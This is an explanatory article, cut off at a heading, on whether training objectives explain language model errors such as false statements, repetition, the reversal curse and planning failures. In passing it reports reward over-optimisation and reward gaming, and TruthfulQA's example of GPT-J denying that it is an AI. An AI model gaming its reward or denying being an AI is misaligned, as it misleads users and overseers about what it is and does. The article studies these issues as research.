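# Explaining language model errors by the training objective

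## Training objectives and the errors they may explain

A language model is a computer program that reads a piece of text and assigns a probability to every word that might come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude write their answers by picking a word according to those probabilities, adding it to the text and repeating the step. The probabilities depend on a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. Developers set the parameters by training, a procedure that computes a score for the model's output and adjusts the parameters to improve it. The training objective is the score that this procedure raises or lowers.

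Language models make characteristic mistakes, such as stating falsehoods fluently, writing more than a question needs, agreeing with users who are wrong, and guessing confidently when they have little information. A common explanation is that training made these outputs likely because they scored well on the objective. This explanation is appealing because the objective is a short formula, while the model is far more complicated. Whether it is a good explanation depends on what the objectives reward and what else shapes a model's answers.

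### The stages of training

Training begins with next-word prediction on existing text. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, illustrates this with "Mary had a little lamb". Given only "Mary", the model assigns probabilities to possible next words. The training procedure compares these predictions with the actual next word, adjusts the parameters to make "had" more probable, and moves on to "Mary had". Strictly, the model predicts tokens, which are often whole words and sometimes parts of words. The result is a base model, which continues text but does not reliably answer questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of a base model that may respond to a question about the French capital by asking the same question about Germany and then Italy, as if the text were a quiz.

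Post-training is everything that comes after pretraining. *Tulu 3* (2024) set out a sequence of three stages. Developers first fine-tune the base model on prompts paired with good answers. They then use preference training, which relies on judgements of which of two answers is better. Finally, they train the model on tasks whose answers can be checked, such as a number or a piece of code that must pass tests. The later stages often use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers and a person, model or program scores them. Training then adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring answers more probable.

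The training stages differ greatly in size. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents a model whose data and intermediate versions are all public. Its base training used up to 5.9 trillion tokens of general text, 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen skills such as mathematics and coding, and a further 50 or 100 billion for handling long documents. The reasoning version then went through preference training on 200,000 prompts and reinforcement learning on about 105,000. For the larger model, base training took roughly 47 days and post-training took nine. The developers also included instructions and worked reasoning in the base training text, so a base model's habits may already reflect somebody's choice of examples.

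The order of post-training stages varies. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model whose recipe Lambert treats as standard, went through large-scale training on checkable answers before its developers added preference rewards. *Rufus-Air* (2026) orders its stages by how easily a model can game each reward, starting with the hardest to game. Some developers, including Xiaomi and Nvidia, now train separate specialist models and then train one final model to match the specialists' probabilities, which adds another objective. Since a released model has been trained on several objectives, attributing an error to one of them requires evidence beyond the error itself.

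### The objectives written out

Language model training involves few formulas. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026), which continues the training of a small model from the earlier OLMo 2 family, uses four: cross-entropy on text, cross-entropy on the assistant's words alone, a preference loss, and a reward from an automatic checker.

Cross-entropy loss is the average negative log probability that the model gives to the training text. For a text of T tokens w₁ to w_T,

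L = −(1/T) Σ log p(wₜ | w₁, …, wₜ₋₁)

Training lowers the loss L. With natural logarithms, a token's loss is 0 if the model gave it a probability of 1, 0.69 if the model gave it 0.5, and 4.6 if the model gave it 0.01. Overconfidence therefore raises the average loss. Suppose one word follows a certain passage 60% of the time and another word follows it the rest of the time. A model that gives the two words probabilities of 60% and 40% has an average loss of 0.67, while a model that gives them 90% and 10% has an average loss of 0.98. The average loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies, which is called calibration. Fine-tuning on example answers uses the same formula but leaves the words of the prompt out of the sum.

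Preference training needs a way to turn choices between answers into numbers. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which supposes that every answer y to a prompt x has a score r(x, y), and that a judge prefers y₁ to y₂ with probability

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)]))

If two answers have equal scores, a judge is equally likely to prefer either one. A one-point lead gives the higher-scoring answer a 73% chance of being preferred, and a two-point lead gives it an 88% chance. Developers fit a reward model, typically a language model altered to output a single number, by minimising the negative log of the probability it assigns to the choices judges made. Adding the same constant to all the scores doesn't change these probabilities, so the fit determines which of two answers would probably be preferred but doesn't set a score above which an answer is true or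 good enough.

The language model then trains against that reward, with a cost for moving away from where it started:

maximise the average of r(x, y) − β · KL(p ‖ p₀)

Here p₀ stands for the probabilities before reward training and p for the current ones. The KL term, short for Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log p(y | x) − log p₀(y | x) over the answers that the model now gives. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give two reasons for the penalty: it keeps the model near the kind of answers on which the reward model is accurate, and it prevents a collapse onto a single high-reward answer. The best possible solution has a simple form,

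p(y | x) = p₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) only makes the probabilities add up to one. Reward training thus reweights what was already there. Take two answers that start at 60% and 40%, and let the less likely one have a reward one point higher. With β = 1 it rises to 64%; with β = 0.1 it passes 99.9%. An answer that started at zero stays at zero whatever its reward. Rafailov and colleagues used this same formula to do without a separate reward model: they solved it for r, put the result into the Bradley–Terry formula, and trained the language model directly on pairs of answers. Their method, DPO, is the preference stage in both OLMo 2 and Olmo 3.

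When answers can be checked automatically, a program computes the reward. *DéjàQ* (2026) writes the objective in the form above, with r restricted to 0 or 1. For example, the mathematics checker for Olmo 3 returns 1 if the final answer equals the reference answer and 0 otherwise. According to *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026), this approach is attractive because developers need no learned reward model, whose noise could drown out the signal. A common algorithm samples a group of answers to one problem and gives each a score equal to its reward minus the group's average reward. If two answers out of eight are right, each right answer scores +0.75 and each wrong one −0.25.

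In practice, training does not always follow the formula. The OLMo 2 settings keep a KL penalty with a small weight of 0.01, while Ettinger and colleagues dropped the penalty and describe that as common. Their final stage also includes ordinary chat, for which a second language model gives a score anywhere between 0 and 1.

### What the objective leaves out

McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped*, separate three factors that make up the problem a model has to solve: the training task, the distribution of examples, and the architecture, meaning the computational tools the network has. The way a system samples words from the finished model is a fourth factor.

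The quiz about capitals shows why the training data need separate treatment. After fine-tuning, the same prompt yields "The capital of France is Paris", even though the loss is still cross-entropy. Fine-tuning changed the text and the portion of it that counted toward the loss, so the base model's odd reply shouldn't be attributed to next-word prediction as such. Errors caused by the architecture can also be wrongly attributed to the objective. A model might fail at rearranging letters because it receives tokens rather than individual letters. McCoy and colleagues gave their models a spelling test to rule this out before considering other causes.

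Sampling happens after training and does not change the model's parameters. Its main control is temperature. The lower the temperature, the more sampling favors the most probable words. CSET notes that always choosing the most probable word tends to make text formulaic, which is why developers often avoid doing so.

### A worked example

Suppose that, for some class of questions with one-word answers, a model assigns 60% probability to answer A and 40% to answer B. Suppose it is also well calibrated, so that A is right in 60% of these cases and B in the rest.

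If a system samples from the unmodified probabilities of a model trained on cross-entropy, it answers A 60% of the time. Its answer differs from the truth with probability 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.48.

Now suppose training awards one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one. A earns 0.6 on average and B earns 0.4, so the model scores highest by always answering A, with an error rate of 40%. Abstaining, for example by answering "I don't know", earns zero, which is less than either answer earns on average. With a KL penalty of β = 0.1, the model would answer A about 92% of the time, and its error rate would be about 42%.

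Finally, if a wrong answer loses three points, answering A has an expected score of 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, and answering B has an expected score of −1.4. Abstaining scores zero, so the model should abstain. With a penalty of c points, answering has a higher expected score than abstaining only if the chance of being right exceeds c/(1 + c), which is 75% here. Penalties like this are one proposed change to how developers score models.

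The models all have the same knowledge, a 60/40 split, but their error rates range from 48% to zero. The drop from 48% to 40% does not require a new objective, because setting the first model's temperature to zero also makes it answer A every time. Someone who saw only the answers could not tell whether a different objective or a different sampling rule had produced them.

### How an objective produces an error

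A training objective can lead to an error because the error scores well, because training gives the model no signal for learning the right behaviour, or because the score measures the wrong thing. Each cause requires a different fix.

Rafailov and colleagues describe a misconception that half of people believe. If the training text reflects that split, a model that assigns the misconception a probability of 50% predicts the text better than one that assigns it zero. A system that samples from that model will state the misconception in half of its answers. A larger model or a longer training run would match the 50% more closely, so improving on the objective does not remove the error. Removing it requires a different objective, different training text or a different sampling rule.

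The group-average rule for checkable answers gives the clearest example of a missing training signal. If all eight sampled answers are wrong, every reward equals the average, so every answer gets zero credit and the model learns nothing from the problem. *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls this a critical failure mode and considers it most severe in domains or styles of reasoning new to the model. Ettinger and colleagues discard such groups, along with groups in which every answer is right, for the same reason. Once a model always reaches the reference answer, a 0-or-1 reward can no longer separate sound reasoning from bad reasoning that happens to end in the right number. The bad reasoning can then persist without training having favoured it, because nothing in the reward discourages it.

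A score measures the wrong thing when it stands in for a quality that the designers could not specify. Lambert describes a 2022 experiment in which Bai and colleagues split a set of preference judgements in half and fitted a reward model to each half. They trained a language model against one reward model and tested it with the other. By about 150,000 training samples, further gains on the first reward model had stopped carrying over to the second, because part of what the language model had learned to satisfy was specific to one half of the data. This test would miss a preference that all the judges shared, such as one for longer answers, because it would appear in both halves and both scores would keep rising. Lambert regards this kind of over-optimisation as unavoidable wherever the reward is itself a learned model. Programs that check answers are less vulnerable, but a test suite still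 covers only the cases that somebody thought to include.

### What an explanation has to predict

It is easy to find a training objective that fits an error already known. If a model's answers are long, for example, one can say that the judges preferred long answers, and one could explain short answers just as easily by a preference for brevity. A useful explanation therefore has to predict which errors occur, on which inputs, and how they change when the objective changes but the data, architecture and sampling stay the same.

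Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, come close to this standard. They started from the loss. Suppose a model gives its most likely answer a probability of 70% on a set of questions but is right on only 60% of them. It could lower its loss by shifting some probability away from that answer on just those questions, and training on cross-entropy should already have made such an easy improvement. The argument also assumes that the model can predict, before it writes the first word, how likely it is to end up at each answer. They derived that base models should be calibrated about the meaning of short answers, but that models need not be after reinforcement learning or when they reason step by step before answering.

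In one study, researchers tested models from the Qwen, Gemini, Mistral and Llama families, with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters, on four sets of questions. They sampled several answers to each question, grouped them by meaning, and took the share of answers in the largest group as the model's confidence. Only base models that answered in a word or a sentence were reliably calibrated.

The result is good evidence that an objective can predict where errors of confidence appear, but the theory is only partly proved. The link between calibration and the absence of easy gains is a theorem, while the claim that training finds those gains is an assumption with partial support. Post-training also changes the data along with the objective, so comparing a base model with its post-trained version does not isolate the objective's effect. In the step-by-step case, calibration failed even though the base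 model, and so its objective, stayed the same. The theory predicted this failure, but only through its premise about what the model can work out in advance, which is not part of the loss.

McCoy and colleagues, whose teleological approach predicts a system's strengths and errors from the problem it was trained to solve, also derived their predictions before testing them. They acknowledge that sensitivity to how common a piece of text is, which they attribute to next-word prediction, would probably arise in any system that models the distribution of text. A correct prediction about where errors occur can therefore be consistent with several objectives, and choosing between them requires a case in which they predict different errors.

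## Repetition, drift and failed planning from word-by-word training, from 2015

Next-word prediction is the oldest of these objectives, and researchers blamed it for errors well before chatbots existed. Most of the complaints concern teacher forcing, which means training the model to predict each word from the true preceding words. When the model generates text, it has to predict from its own earlier words instead. Researchers have linked this mismatch, or the left-to-right order of prediction, to text that drifts or loops, facts that a model recalls in only one direction, and failures to plan ahead. For each of these errors, researchers have also tested whether changing the objective, the training text or the sampling rule removes it.

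### Exposure bias

*Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks* (Bengio, Vinyals and colleagues, 2015) described the problem in systems that caption photographs. Training always supplies a correct beginning, so the model is never trained to continue from a wrong word. After one early mistake, the caption so far is unlike the beginnings in the training text, and the next prediction is more likely to be wrong too. Ranzato and colleagues named this exposure bias in the same year.

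The damage depends on what happens after the first mistake. Suppose a model picks a wrong word 1% of the time when all the preceding words are right. It will make about one mistake in 100 words if it recovers at once, but about 37 if every word after the first mistake is also wrong. Cross-entropy loss reflects only the 1% error rate, because it scores predictions made from true text, so two models with the same loss can behave very differently when they continue from their own output.

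Scheduled sampling, the remedy that Bengio and colleagues proposed, replaces some of the true preceding words with words the model picks itself, rarely at first and more often as training goes on. On a standard set of captioned photographs it raised BLEU-4, a score based on short word sequences shared with human captions, from 28.8 to 30.6. Using the model's own words throughout training lowered the score to 11.2. Huszár (2015), in *How (not) to Train your Generative Model*, criticised the method because the target remains the true next word even when the word before it has changed. If a caption reads "two dogs" and the model has picked "one" as its first word, training still pushes it towards "dogs", which gives "one dogs". He showed that the model that scores best on this objective is not the one that matches real text. The improvement in captions is therefore weak evidence that exposure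 bias had caused the original errors.

Later studies tried to measure exposure bias directly. *Exposure Bias versus Self-Recovery* (He et al., 2021) compared how language models continued real text with how they continued text they had written themselves. If exposure bias were severe, the real beginnings should have led to much better text. The difference was small and did not seem to grow as the text went on, and the models showed some ability to recover from bad beginnings. *Why Exposure Bias Matters* (Arora et al., 2022) did find that errors accumulate, and argued that the usual loss does not capture this because it relies on true prefixes.

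The effect is clearer in machine translation. Wang and Sennrich (2020), in *On Exposure Bias, Hallucination, and Domain Shift in Neural Machine Translation*, tested translation systems on text from unfamiliar subject areas, where they sometimes produce fluent sentences unrelated to the original. They attributed part of this problem to exposure bias and made it less frequent by training the systems on their own translations. Exposure bias may do less harm in open-ended prose, which has many acceptable ways to continue after an odd word, than in translation, which has few. It should also matter less after reinforcement learning, because the model then trains on prefixes it generated itself.

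### Repetition

Base models often get stuck in loops, repeating the same sentence. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, had GPT-2, an OpenAI base model from that year, continue passages from the web. When the system always picked the most probable next word, about 74% of the continuations ended in a repeating phrase, compared with 0.3% of the human originals. When it sampled from the model's unmodified probabilities, the rate was 0.2%. The model's parameters were the same in both cases, so the training objective alone does not produce the loops.

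A biased coin shows why the most probable text can be so unlike ordinary text. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most probable sequence of 100 tosses is 100 heads, although nearly every real sequence contains around 40 tails. A model that predicted this coin perfectly would still produce only heads if it always picked the likelier side. Holtzman and colleagues also found that each repetition of a phrase raised the probability that the model gave to another repetition. The higher probability may even be accurate, since a web page that has repeated a line five times will probably repeat it again.

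Unmodified sampling occasionally picks a very improbable word, and the text becomes incoherent. Holtzman and colleagues proposed nucleus sampling, which samples only from the smallest set of words whose probabilities add up to a chosen total, such as 95%. With this method, repetition stayed at 0.4%, and human judges rated the text more highly.

Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training*, placed the fault in the loss and changed it. At each position t they added the penalty

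−Σ log(1 − p(c | w₁, …, wₜ₋₁))

where the sum runs over the words c that have already appeared in the passage, leaving out the true next word. A repeated word with a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69 to the loss, and one with a probability of 0.01 adds only 0.01. With the most probable word chosen at every step, 44% of the four-word sequences in the original model's text were repeats. The penalty reduced this to 28%. When the researchers also penalised repeats in continuations that the model had written itself, the share fell to 6%, against 0.6% in human text. The model's ability to predict real text barely changed.

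The larger gain came from training on the model's own output, as the exposure-bias account would predict. But a different sampling rule removes the loops without any training, so it is hard to call next-word prediction the cause. Li and colleagues (2023), in *Repetition In Repetition Out*, also found that models loop more when their training data contain more repetition. The loops seem to need probabilities fitted to somewhat repetitive text, a context in which each repetition makes the next more likely, and a rule that always picks the most likely word.

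### The reversal curse

Sampling rules can't fix an error if the model gives the right answer no more probability than a random one. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, found such an error in how models recall facts. They invented celebrities, such as "Daphne Barrington", the director of "A Journey Through Time", so that no model could have seen them in earlier training. The training sentences always put the name first for 30 of the facts and the description first for another 30. Each fact was paraphrased 30 times, and other facts appeared in both orders so that the model could learn to reverse them.

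After fine-tuning on this text, the largest GPT-3 model, with 175 billion parameters, could supply the name from the description 96.7% of the time when the training text put the description first, but 0% of the time when it put the name first. Across 12 training runs of four model sizes, models trained with the name first never gave the correct name a significantly higher probability than a random name. Larger models, a dataset more than ten times the size, and a switch from statements to questions and answers did not help. Yet a model that has "A is B" in its prompt can easily work out "B is A", so the failure concerns facts stored in the parameters.

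Berglund and colleagues also tested for the pattern with facts about real people. They asked GPT-4 for the parents of 1,000 celebrities, and it named a parent for 79% of them. When given the parent's name, it named the famous child 33% of the time, even though one correct answer in ten attempts counted as a success. For example, it could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but could not name her son when given her name. This is weaker evidence, because nobody outside OpenAI knows how often each order occurs in the training text, and GPT-4's post-training may discourage answers about private individuals. Base models from Meta's first Llama family, which had no such post-training, showed the same imbalance.

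The explanation from the objective starts with the term that training adjusts. For a text consisting of A followed by B, next-word prediction raises

log p(A) + log p(B | A)

By the rules of probability, log p(A) + log p(B | A) equals log p(B) + log p(A | B), so a system that stored the joint probability of A and B could answer in either direction. A language model doesn't store this joint probability. It computes p(A | B) by running the network with B as input, and when A comes before B in the training text, no term in the loss depends on that computation. Berglund and colleagues call the update "myopic" because it may attach information about B to the model's representation of A, but nothing makes it attach information about A to the representation of B. *The Factorization Curse* (Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues, 2024) generalises the point. A text of D tokens can be predicted in D! different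 orders, which in theory all give the same total probability, but a model may be excellent in the order it trained on and useless in the others.

This explains why the objective permits the error, but not why models make it almost every time. If the training text usually states facts in both orders, learning to reverse facts should improve a model's predictions and so lower its loss. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) tested this under nearly ideal conditions, using an artificial world of 20,000 facts and training text that gave all but 200 of them in both directions. Models trained on next-word prediction still scored near 0% when asked to reverse the remaining 200. They evidently learned each direction as a separate item, although a general rule was available.

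### Reversal under other objectives

If left-to-right prediction causes these errors, models trained with other objectives should make fewer of them. An early comparison in *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) supports this. GLM, which was trained to fill in blanks, scored about 80% on a reversal task, while Llama scored 0%. The two models differ in many ways besides their objective, but a fine-tuning method that let Llama use context from both sides also raised its score by about 70 points.

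In a more careful test, Kitouni and colleagues trained models on artificial pairs of a key and a value, each several tokens long, and then asked for the value given the key (forward) or the key given the value (backward). Models trained with ordinary next-word prediction scored 100% forward and 0% backward, as did models trained on the text plus a copy with every token in reverse order. The reversed copy did not help because it also reverses the names. A model that has learned to write "Barrington Daphne" after a description has still not learned to start the name with "Daphne".

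In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) keep names intact while reversing the text around them, and report far better results on reversal tasks. The method needs a program to find the names first. It can also lead a model to reverse relations that hold in only one direction, such as parent and child. When Kitouni and colleagues trained a model on such relations using this method, it drew the incorrect inference 44% of the time, until they added markers to show which text was reversed.

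Kitouni and colleagues got their best results by hiding a random share of the tokens, anywhere from none to all, and training the model to restore them from the remaining tokens on either side. This model scored 100% in both directions. Hiding a fixed share gave only 21% forward and 22% backward, partly because it often leaves some of a long name visible. They got consistent results when they repeated the comparison with the same architecture for every objective, a control that few experiments include. Learning to predict in every order is harder than learning one order, and the advantage shrinks on real text. On questions drawn from Wikipedia, the random-share model answered 7.9% of backward questions against 4.3% for next-word prediction, but only 11% of forward questions against 14%.

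Masked diffusion language models use this kind of objective at full scale. They start from a row of blanks and fill in more of them at each step. *Large Language Diffusion Models* (Nie et al., 2025) presented LLaDA, an 8-billion-parameter model built to test whether this approach could compete with ordinary language models. When given lines from famous Chinese poems, LLaDA scored around 50% at producing the next line and a few points less at producing the previous one. GPT-4o, a far stronger model overall, dropped from 83% going forward to 34% going backward. The objective seems to remove most of the asymmetry, although LLaDA's gap is small partly because it is much worse than GPT-4o in the forward direction.

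Jeon, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse*, argue that the training objective cannot fully explain even why these models mitigate the reversal curse. Masking turns the sentence "A is B" into the exercise "[blank] is B". The reverse question is "B is [blank]", which the model never practised, so something besides the objective must transfer what it learned with the blank in one position to the other.

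They explain this by how the network stores and finds information. In a single-layer network, the support that B gives to the answer A is the product α × Y. Y records how strongly B suggests A, and α is the attention from the blank to B, which depends on their positions. Training on "[blank] is B" raises Y. The reverse question uses the same Y if the architecture keeps position out of the stored information and the blank still attends to B from the other side. Both conditions depend on the position encoding, the part of the architecture that represents where each token is.

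Jeon and colleagues then changed only the position encoding, keeping the objective and the data fixed. Every version answered at least 98% of the forward questions correctly on sequences of ten tokens. On reverse questions, an encoding that mixes position into the stored information scored 11.5%, the encoding most common in current language models scored 43.1%, and one that only adjusts attention by distance scored 99.8%. A one-layer next-word model scored zero. In this small setting, the objective determines whether the model learns anything usable in reverse, and how much of it the model can use depends on the architecture. The formal results cover only one layer. However, when the researchers fine-tuned LLaDA on facts in one direction, the probability of the correct reverse answer also rose, though it stayed below that of the forward answer.

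When Coda-Forno and colleagues masked words as usual but never hid the entity that the reverse question asks for, reverse accuracy fell from as high as 100% to 0% on all three datasets where they could run the test. One of their successful methods kept the next-word loss and changed only the text, placing a copy of each sentence with blanks before the complete version. Its reverse accuracy reached 45% on the fictitious celebrities. The explanation therefore has more to do with which words a model has to predict from which others than with the next-word loss itself. Developers can change these prediction tasks through the text as well as through the loss.

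They also examined what the successful models had learned. The models' internal states for "A is B" and "B is A" were far apart, though they should be close together if a model had stored one fact that it could read in both directions. A simple classifier also could not reliably distinguish a fact paired with its reverse from some other pairs of facts. The models seem to have stored the reverse as a second entry, although the two entries could still be linked in a more complicated way.

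### The path-star task

*The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) describes a case in which a model is trained to make exactly the right prediction and still fails to learn it. This is stranger than the reversal curse, which concerns a prediction the model was never trained to make.

Bachmann and Nagarajan begin with the familiar argument against language models that small errors compound. If a model has a 1% chance of error at each token, the chance of at least one error in 200 tokens exceeds 86%. This argument assumes that the model has learned a good predictor and makes errors only when using it to generate text. In that case, a program that checks the output and backtracks could recover the right answer. Bachmann and Nagarajan ask whether teacher forcing always produces a good predictor, because checking the output can't recover a plan that the model never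 learned.

The test is a puzzle about a graph with one central node and several branches. Suppose node 7 is the centre, one branch runs 7, 2, 9, 4 and the other runs 7, 5, 1, 8. The model receives the connections in random order, together with the start 7 and the goal 4, and has to write the path 7, 2, 9, 4. An easy method is to start at the goal and trace the connections back, because only one node leads to 4 and only one leads to that node.

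Under teacher forcing, the model is given the true earlier nodes of the path as it learns to predict each next one. To predict 9 after 7, 2, it only needs to find the connection that begins with 2. It can predict 4 after 9 in the same way. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's unintentional cues. The method fails only for the first choice, between 2 and 5, because the centre, 7, connects to both.

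A model that follows connections perfectly but guesses the first step has a loss of 0.69 on that step and almost none on the others. Its loss would fall further if it chose correctly, so the objective does not favour the error. The correct choice is hard to learn because finding the right first node takes a chain of backward steps, and a mistake in any one of them leaves the answer no better than a guess. If training has to find the right operation for each of four steps among ten candidates, there are 10,000 combinations and only one of them improves the loss. Predicting the later nodes could have helped the model learn each step separately, but once it can predict them by following connections, they no longer provide a training signal for the route back from the goal.

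Bachmann and Nagarajan trained three models on 200,000 graphs each: a small Transformer, the larger pretrained GPT-2, and Mamba, which has a recurrent architecture. On most graph types, the models fitted the training graphs perfectly but solved about 1/d of the new graphs, the score expected from picking one of the d branches at random. The new graphs had the same shape as the training graphs, so the models did not fail because the problem was unfamiliar.

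Several checks support the proposed mechanism. When the researchers supplied a randomly chosen first node, the models followed that branch to its end almost 100% of the time, whether or not it led to the goal. When they supplied the correct first node, the small Transformer completed even 40-step paths with few errors, so compounding errors did not explain the failure. When they trained GPT-2 to predict only the first node, it did no better than before. The trick therefore does harm by removing the supervision that the later nodes would have provided, and the first step is too hard to learn without it.

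They also tried two changes to training. Reversed training has the model write the path from the goal to the start, so that each node follows from the one before. Teacherless training keeps the original order but replaces the true earlier nodes with an uninformative symbol, so the model has to predict the entire path from the graph alone. GPT-2 solved these percentages of new graphs:

| Branches | Nodes per path | Teacher forcing | Teacherless | Reversed |
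|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 48.9 | 99.9 | 99.9 |
| 2 | 20 | 49.2 | 0.0 | 99.9 |
| 5 | 5 | 19.4 | 99.0 | 99.6 |
| 10 | 5 | 10.3 | 97.8 | 99.8 |
| 20 | 5 | 3.5 | 0.0 | 99.9 |

Reversal shows that the models can express and learn the solution, and teacherless training shows that removing the true prefix can be enough to make a model find it. During teacherless training, accuracy rose first on the nodes nearest the goal, as expected if the model was working backwards. But the method failed completely on long paths and on graphs with 20 branches. With it, the small Transformer solved only the easiest graph, and Mamba solved none.

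Bachmann and Nagarajan suspect that models have a similar problem with stories. An author writes a plot twist with its later explanation already in mind, but a model that sees the twist can predict the explanation without learning to plan it. They had not tested very large models, and they say it is unclear whether the failure extends to ordinary text.

### Training beyond the next token

Follow-up work has weakened the case that teacher forcing in itself causes the path-star failure. *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024) accepts the teacherless remedy as further evidence that teacher forcing is at fault, but points out that the remedy worked inconsistently. The paper also found that teacher-forced models can learn the task in other setups, such as when training includes the same graph with several different goals. These examples make it clear that the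 first step depends on the goal.

*Looking beyond the next token* (Thankaraj, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) edits the training text but keeps teacher forcing, the architecture and almost all of the usual loss. Its method, Trelawney, copies a piece of the later text to an earlier point and puts special markers around it. In the path-star task, some training examples remain unedited, and the others show one or more later nodes just before the first choice. The model cannot predict those nodes by following connections from the previous node, because the previous node has not appeared yet.

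On graphs with five-node paths, accuracy rose from chance to 100% with 2, 5 or 20 branches, even when the model answered without an inserted hint. On ten-node paths with two branches, accuracy without a hint stayed near 50%, but a version trained on hints of varying length and position reached 91% when it first wrote its own hint. On a separate task, carrying out a standard graph algorithm step by step, the same approach raised accuracy on the largest graphs from 27% to 48%. These results count against the claim that next-word prediction cannot teach planning. They fit the narrower claim that it fails when a decision appears in the text before the information that explains it, and they suggest why a model that writes out its reasoning before answering can avoid the problem.

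Changing the objective also works. On a two-branch version of the task, Kitouni and colleagues got 50% with next-word prediction and 100% with their method of masking a random share of the words. Next-word prediction with reversed copies of the text added got 49%. Reversal may have worked for Bachmann and Nagarajan because their model also gave its answer in reverse.

*Roll the dice & look before you leap* (Nagarajan and colleagues, 2025) came closer to testing the conjecture about stories by using small artificial tasks that call for original output, such as finding new connections in a graph or constructing new patterns. Models trained on next-word prediction copied more from their training examples than models given teacherless or diffusion training, which produced more varied and original answers. The tasks are far simpler than fiction, but they test invention, unlike the path-star task,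 which has a single correct answer.

Developers of general-purpose models have adopted milder versions of multi-token training. In *Better & Faster Large Language Models via Multi-token Prediction*, Gloeckle and colleagues (2024) trained models to predict several tokens at once from the same prefix. Their 13-billion-parameter model solved 12% more problems on a standard programming test than a comparable next-word model, and the benefit grew with model size. DeepSeek-V3, released the same year, also predicts an extra token during training, but the part of the network that predicts it receives the true token in between. That part could still use the Clever Hans cheat on a path-star graph, so training a model with multi-token prediction does not by itself force it to plan.

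## False statements from imitating text, from 2021

A language model trained to predict the next word can write fluent, relevant text that is false. It may repeat falsehoods it learned from its training text. Even if every sentence in that text is true, some facts appear too rarely for the model to learn, so it writes a plausible guess instead. In 2021, researchers studied repeated falsehoods using questions about common misconceptions. From 2023 onwards, researchers used probability theory to work out how many errors would remain if the training text contained no falsehoods.

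### Common misconceptions

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) contains 817 short questions that some people answer wrongly, covering 38 subjects such as health, law and conspiracy theories. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the largest GPT-3 model answered that you will have seven years of bad luck. Lin and colleagues call this an imitative falsehood, a false answer that has a high probability in the training text. In another example, GPT-J, a smaller public model, denied being an artificial intelligence when asked, as almost any human writer would.

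Imitative falsehoods differ from failures to learn. GPT-3 showed a failure to learn when it gave 14,812 as the product of 1,241 and 123, instead of 152,643. Wrong arithmetic raises the loss, so a better-trained model should make fewer such mistakes. But repeating a common misconception can lower the loss, so Lin and colleagues expected larger models to do worse on their questions, although larger models do better on most tests.

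The GPT-3 results fit this prediction. Human judges rated an answer as true if it asserted nothing false, so "I have no comment" counted as true. They also recorded whether each answer was informative. The models always chose the most probable next word. The table gives the percentage of answers in each category.

| GPT-3 parameters | True | Informative | True and informative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 350 million | 37.0 | 72.7 | 14.2 |
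| 1.3 billion | 31.9 | 86.3 | 19.3 |
| 6.7 billion | 23.6 | 95.5 | 19.3 |
| 175 billion | 20.4 | 97.6 | 18.2 |

The share of false answers rose with model size from 63% to 80%, but the share of true and informative answers didn't fall. The smallest model often avoided false answers by giving uninformative ones. Larger models also did worse when choosing between true and false answers that the researchers supplied, so the trend doesn't depend on how the judges treated evasive free-text answers.

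The way Lin and colleagues selected their questions could also have produced the trend. They tested their first questions on the largest GPT-3 model and discarded those it consistently answered correctly, which left 437. They then wrote another 380 without testing them. However, the trend also appeared in the family of models that includes GPT-J, which played no part in the selection. Odd wording in some questions might also have confused GPT-3, so the researchers changed one to three words in each question to turn it into ordinary trivia. Larger models did better on these versions. Paraphrasing the original questions made little difference to the scores.

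These checks make odd wording an unlikely explanation. They don't show how often the training text states each misconception, which the imitation account depends on.

The prompt also had a large effect on truthfulness. With a prompt that encouraged truthful answers, the largest GPT-3 model gave true answers to 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for a person with internet access. With a prompt that encouraged misleading answers, the same model with the same parameters scored 12.5%. Next-word prediction trains a model to estimate how likely an answer is given the text before it, so a different introduction can make a different answer more likely. However, the truthful prompt mostly made the model more evasive, and the share of answers that were both true and informative rose only from 18% to 21%.

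Post-training soon changed the relationship between model size and truthfulness. Lin and colleagues reported that early post-trained models from OpenAI and Anthropic became more truthful again at the largest sizes. Anthropic had trained its model to behave as though it always had a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless answers. Without this training, the model became less truthful with size, as GPT-3 did. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues note that several kinds of preference training have since made models less likely to repeat misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

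The questions and their reference answers have also been public since 2021, so newer models may have seen them during training, a problem called contamination. A high score could now reflect memorised answers. The finding that larger models are less truthful is best read as a result about base models of that period.

### Facts that appear only once

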